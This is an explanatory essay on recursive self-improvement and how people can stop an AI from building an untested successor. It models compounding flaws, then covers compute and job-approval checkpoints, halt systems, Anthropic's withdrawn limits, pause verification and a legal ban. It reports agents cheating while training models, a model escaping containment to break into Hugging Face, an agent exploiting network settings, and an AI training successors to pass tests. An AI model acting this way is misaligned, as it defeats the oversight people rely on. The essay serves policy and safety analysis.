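A simple formula shows what the outcome depends on. Let *e* be the share of tasks on which a model does something its developers would reject. Then

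*e*ₙ₊₁ = *a*(1 − *d*)*e*ₙ

where *a* is how many times as common the bad behaviour would be in the next model if nobody checked it, and *d* is the share that developers find and remove. Suppose the first model misbehaves on 100 of every 100,000 tasks, and the rate would double at each handover without checks (*a* = 2):

| Share removed at each handover | Change per handover | Bad results per 100,000 tasks after 5 handovers | After 10 handovers |
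|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | × 1.2 | 249 | 619 |
| 50% | × 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | × 0.8 | 33 | 11 |

Removing 60 percent of the flaws instead of 40 percent makes the tenth successor nearly 60 times as safe by this measure. Even then, the rate won't fall to zero if each training run also adds new flaws. If each handover added 20 bad results per 100,000 tasks, the last row would stay at 100.

The share of flaws that developers remove could also fall over time. If the old model checks the new one, it may miss the flaws they share, much as panels of AI judges accept the same wrong answers. Each round of testing also leaves behind the flaws that the tests are worst at finding. Over ten handovers, people would have two and a half years to notice the trend if each training run took three months, but only ten months if each took one month.

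There is good evidence that present models have such flaws. Agents have cheated while training other models, and in July 2026 an OpenAI research model got around its containment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But these incidents don't show whether flaws grow or shrink from one generation to the next. To find out, a developer would have to run the same hidden tests on several generations of AI-trained models, and none has done so yet.

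### Four points where people can stop a successor

Before a new model can take over, somebody has to provide processors, allow the training job, judge the result and put the model to use. People can refuse at each of these points.

**Processors.** A frontier pretraining run is so large that the people who allocate a cluster's processors would almost certainly notice it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had put its largest planned training run on hold and paused reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Limits on processors are much less effective against fine-tuning, which needs only a tiny share of a cluster.

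**Approval of a job.** In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The aim is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, though OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make one as rigorous. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current controls. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access because it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research.

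People can also stop a job after it has started. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, and output also stops if the system fails.

Making the decision can take much longer than 35 seconds. On September 20, an agent in a training task used a mistake in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. The system also covers only work in which a model generates output, such as an agent supervising a training job. A job that only fits weights to existing text generates no output, so people may have to cancel it separately.

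**Evaluation of a checkpoint.** OpenAI reviews a model and its safeguards before staff can use it in their ordinary work, and again before public release. The first review tests, among other things, whether the model gets around security restrictions and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. An internal safety group can examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

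For self-training, this first review matters more than the one before public release. Once staff can use the model, it has access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, and can start helping to build the next model. But the review is only as reliable as its tests, and an AI that knew the tests could train its successor to pass them.

**Release.** OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Withholding a model protects the public from its direct effects but does little to slow a feedback loop inside the company, where researchers may still be able to use the model.

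The company controls all four points, so outsiders must trust it to use them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

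### Anthropic's withdrawn limits on Claude

A company can also limit how much its models help other people build frontier AI. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the models' documentation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Claude would be less effective at tasks such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. Users would not be told when this happened. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

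Willison objected to a model that would silently corrupt its answers, and Anthropic withdrew the plan after researchers protested widely. The secrecy was a serious flaw, because a researcher whose experiment failed could not have known whether the idea was bad or Claude had corrupted its answers. The limits would also have done little to slow the leading company, since Anthropic could still use its best model for its own research.

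Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested the reverse. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement and offered this as advice to those who do. He wrote that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", but this doesn't follow, because a competitor could use the top model to build a better one. The rule would then apply to that competitor, so it might keep companies closer together.

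### What 25 researchers thought of red lines

A red line is a limit that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when an AI system crosses it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 about whether AI research needs such limits. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on red lines.

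Even supporters of limits saw problems with them. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with the actual danger. A broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is closer to the danger but hard to measure. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is also hard to measure. The researchers also worried about enforcement and timing. One said that limits could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late.

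Almost all of them favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Transparency matters more if the most capable models stay inside companies. Of the 20 who gave a clear prediction, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only four expected a public release.

The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before AI took over much of the coding at the leading companies.

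Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, reports that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies have since signed a statement warning that their companies could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately pace it. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Field recommends public hearings under oath, a government-run test of how long a task AI can complete, and funding for ways to verify a treaty.

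### A pause that others can verify

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. A company that stopped alone would mostly hand the lead to a competitor. An agreement to pause would have to cover several well-funded companies in more than one country and specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

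Verification is the hardest part. Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that kept training in secret could end up ahead of everyone else. Inspectors might find a large cluster by its power use, but they would still need to know whether it was training a successor or serving customers. Their job gets harder each year as reaching the same ability takes fewer chips. Arms-control treaties show that rivals can verify such agreements, but building the methods and trust took decades.

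Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, doubts that the companies would agree, since several are competing to go public. Anthropic published its proposal a week after confidentially filing to go public itself. In February, it had dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Both facts are reasons to doubt Anthropic would pause without outside pressure, but they don't make the proposal less workable.

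### For and against a legal ban

A government could instead ban recursive self-improvement. Field and colleagues cite an international statement by AI scientists in Beijing that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Under such a rule, AI could still do most of the work if a person approved each new model.

The main argument for a ban is that voluntary controls are weakest when they matter most. If one company shortens its safety reviews to get ahead, its competitors will feel pressure to do the same. A law would bind every company in the country, so none would lose ground to a domestic competitor by taking time over its reviews. In the example of compounding flaws, that time could determine whether the rate shrinks or grows. A government can also lift a ban that proves unnecessary, but people may not be able to regain control of an AI system once they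 have lost it.

One argument against a ban is that lawmakers would struggle to define it. A researcher in the interviews pointed out that even an ordinary compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for a chip, can improve an AI system, so a broad ban could forbid routine engineering. A narrow ban on AI that builds its successor with no human involvement would miss most of what is happening now, because people still supervise the work at Anthropic and OpenAI. A company could also get around the narrow ban by having someone sign a form for each new model, without changing anything else.

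A national ban would also leave developers in other countries free to continue. Some of the researchers feared that strict enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. The ban could hold back useful work, including safety research like the weak-supervision experiments that Claude agents ran at Anthropic.

The case for a narrow rule is stronger than the case for a broad ban. A government could require independent testers to examine each frontier model before it helps train the next one, and require companies to report their largest training runs. Inspectors could check compliance against records of jobs and model access, without deciding what counts as self-improvement. This rule would protect against a chain of untested successors, but a company could still speed up with people in charge. To limit the speed, governments would have to restrict computing power or agree on a verifiable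 pause.
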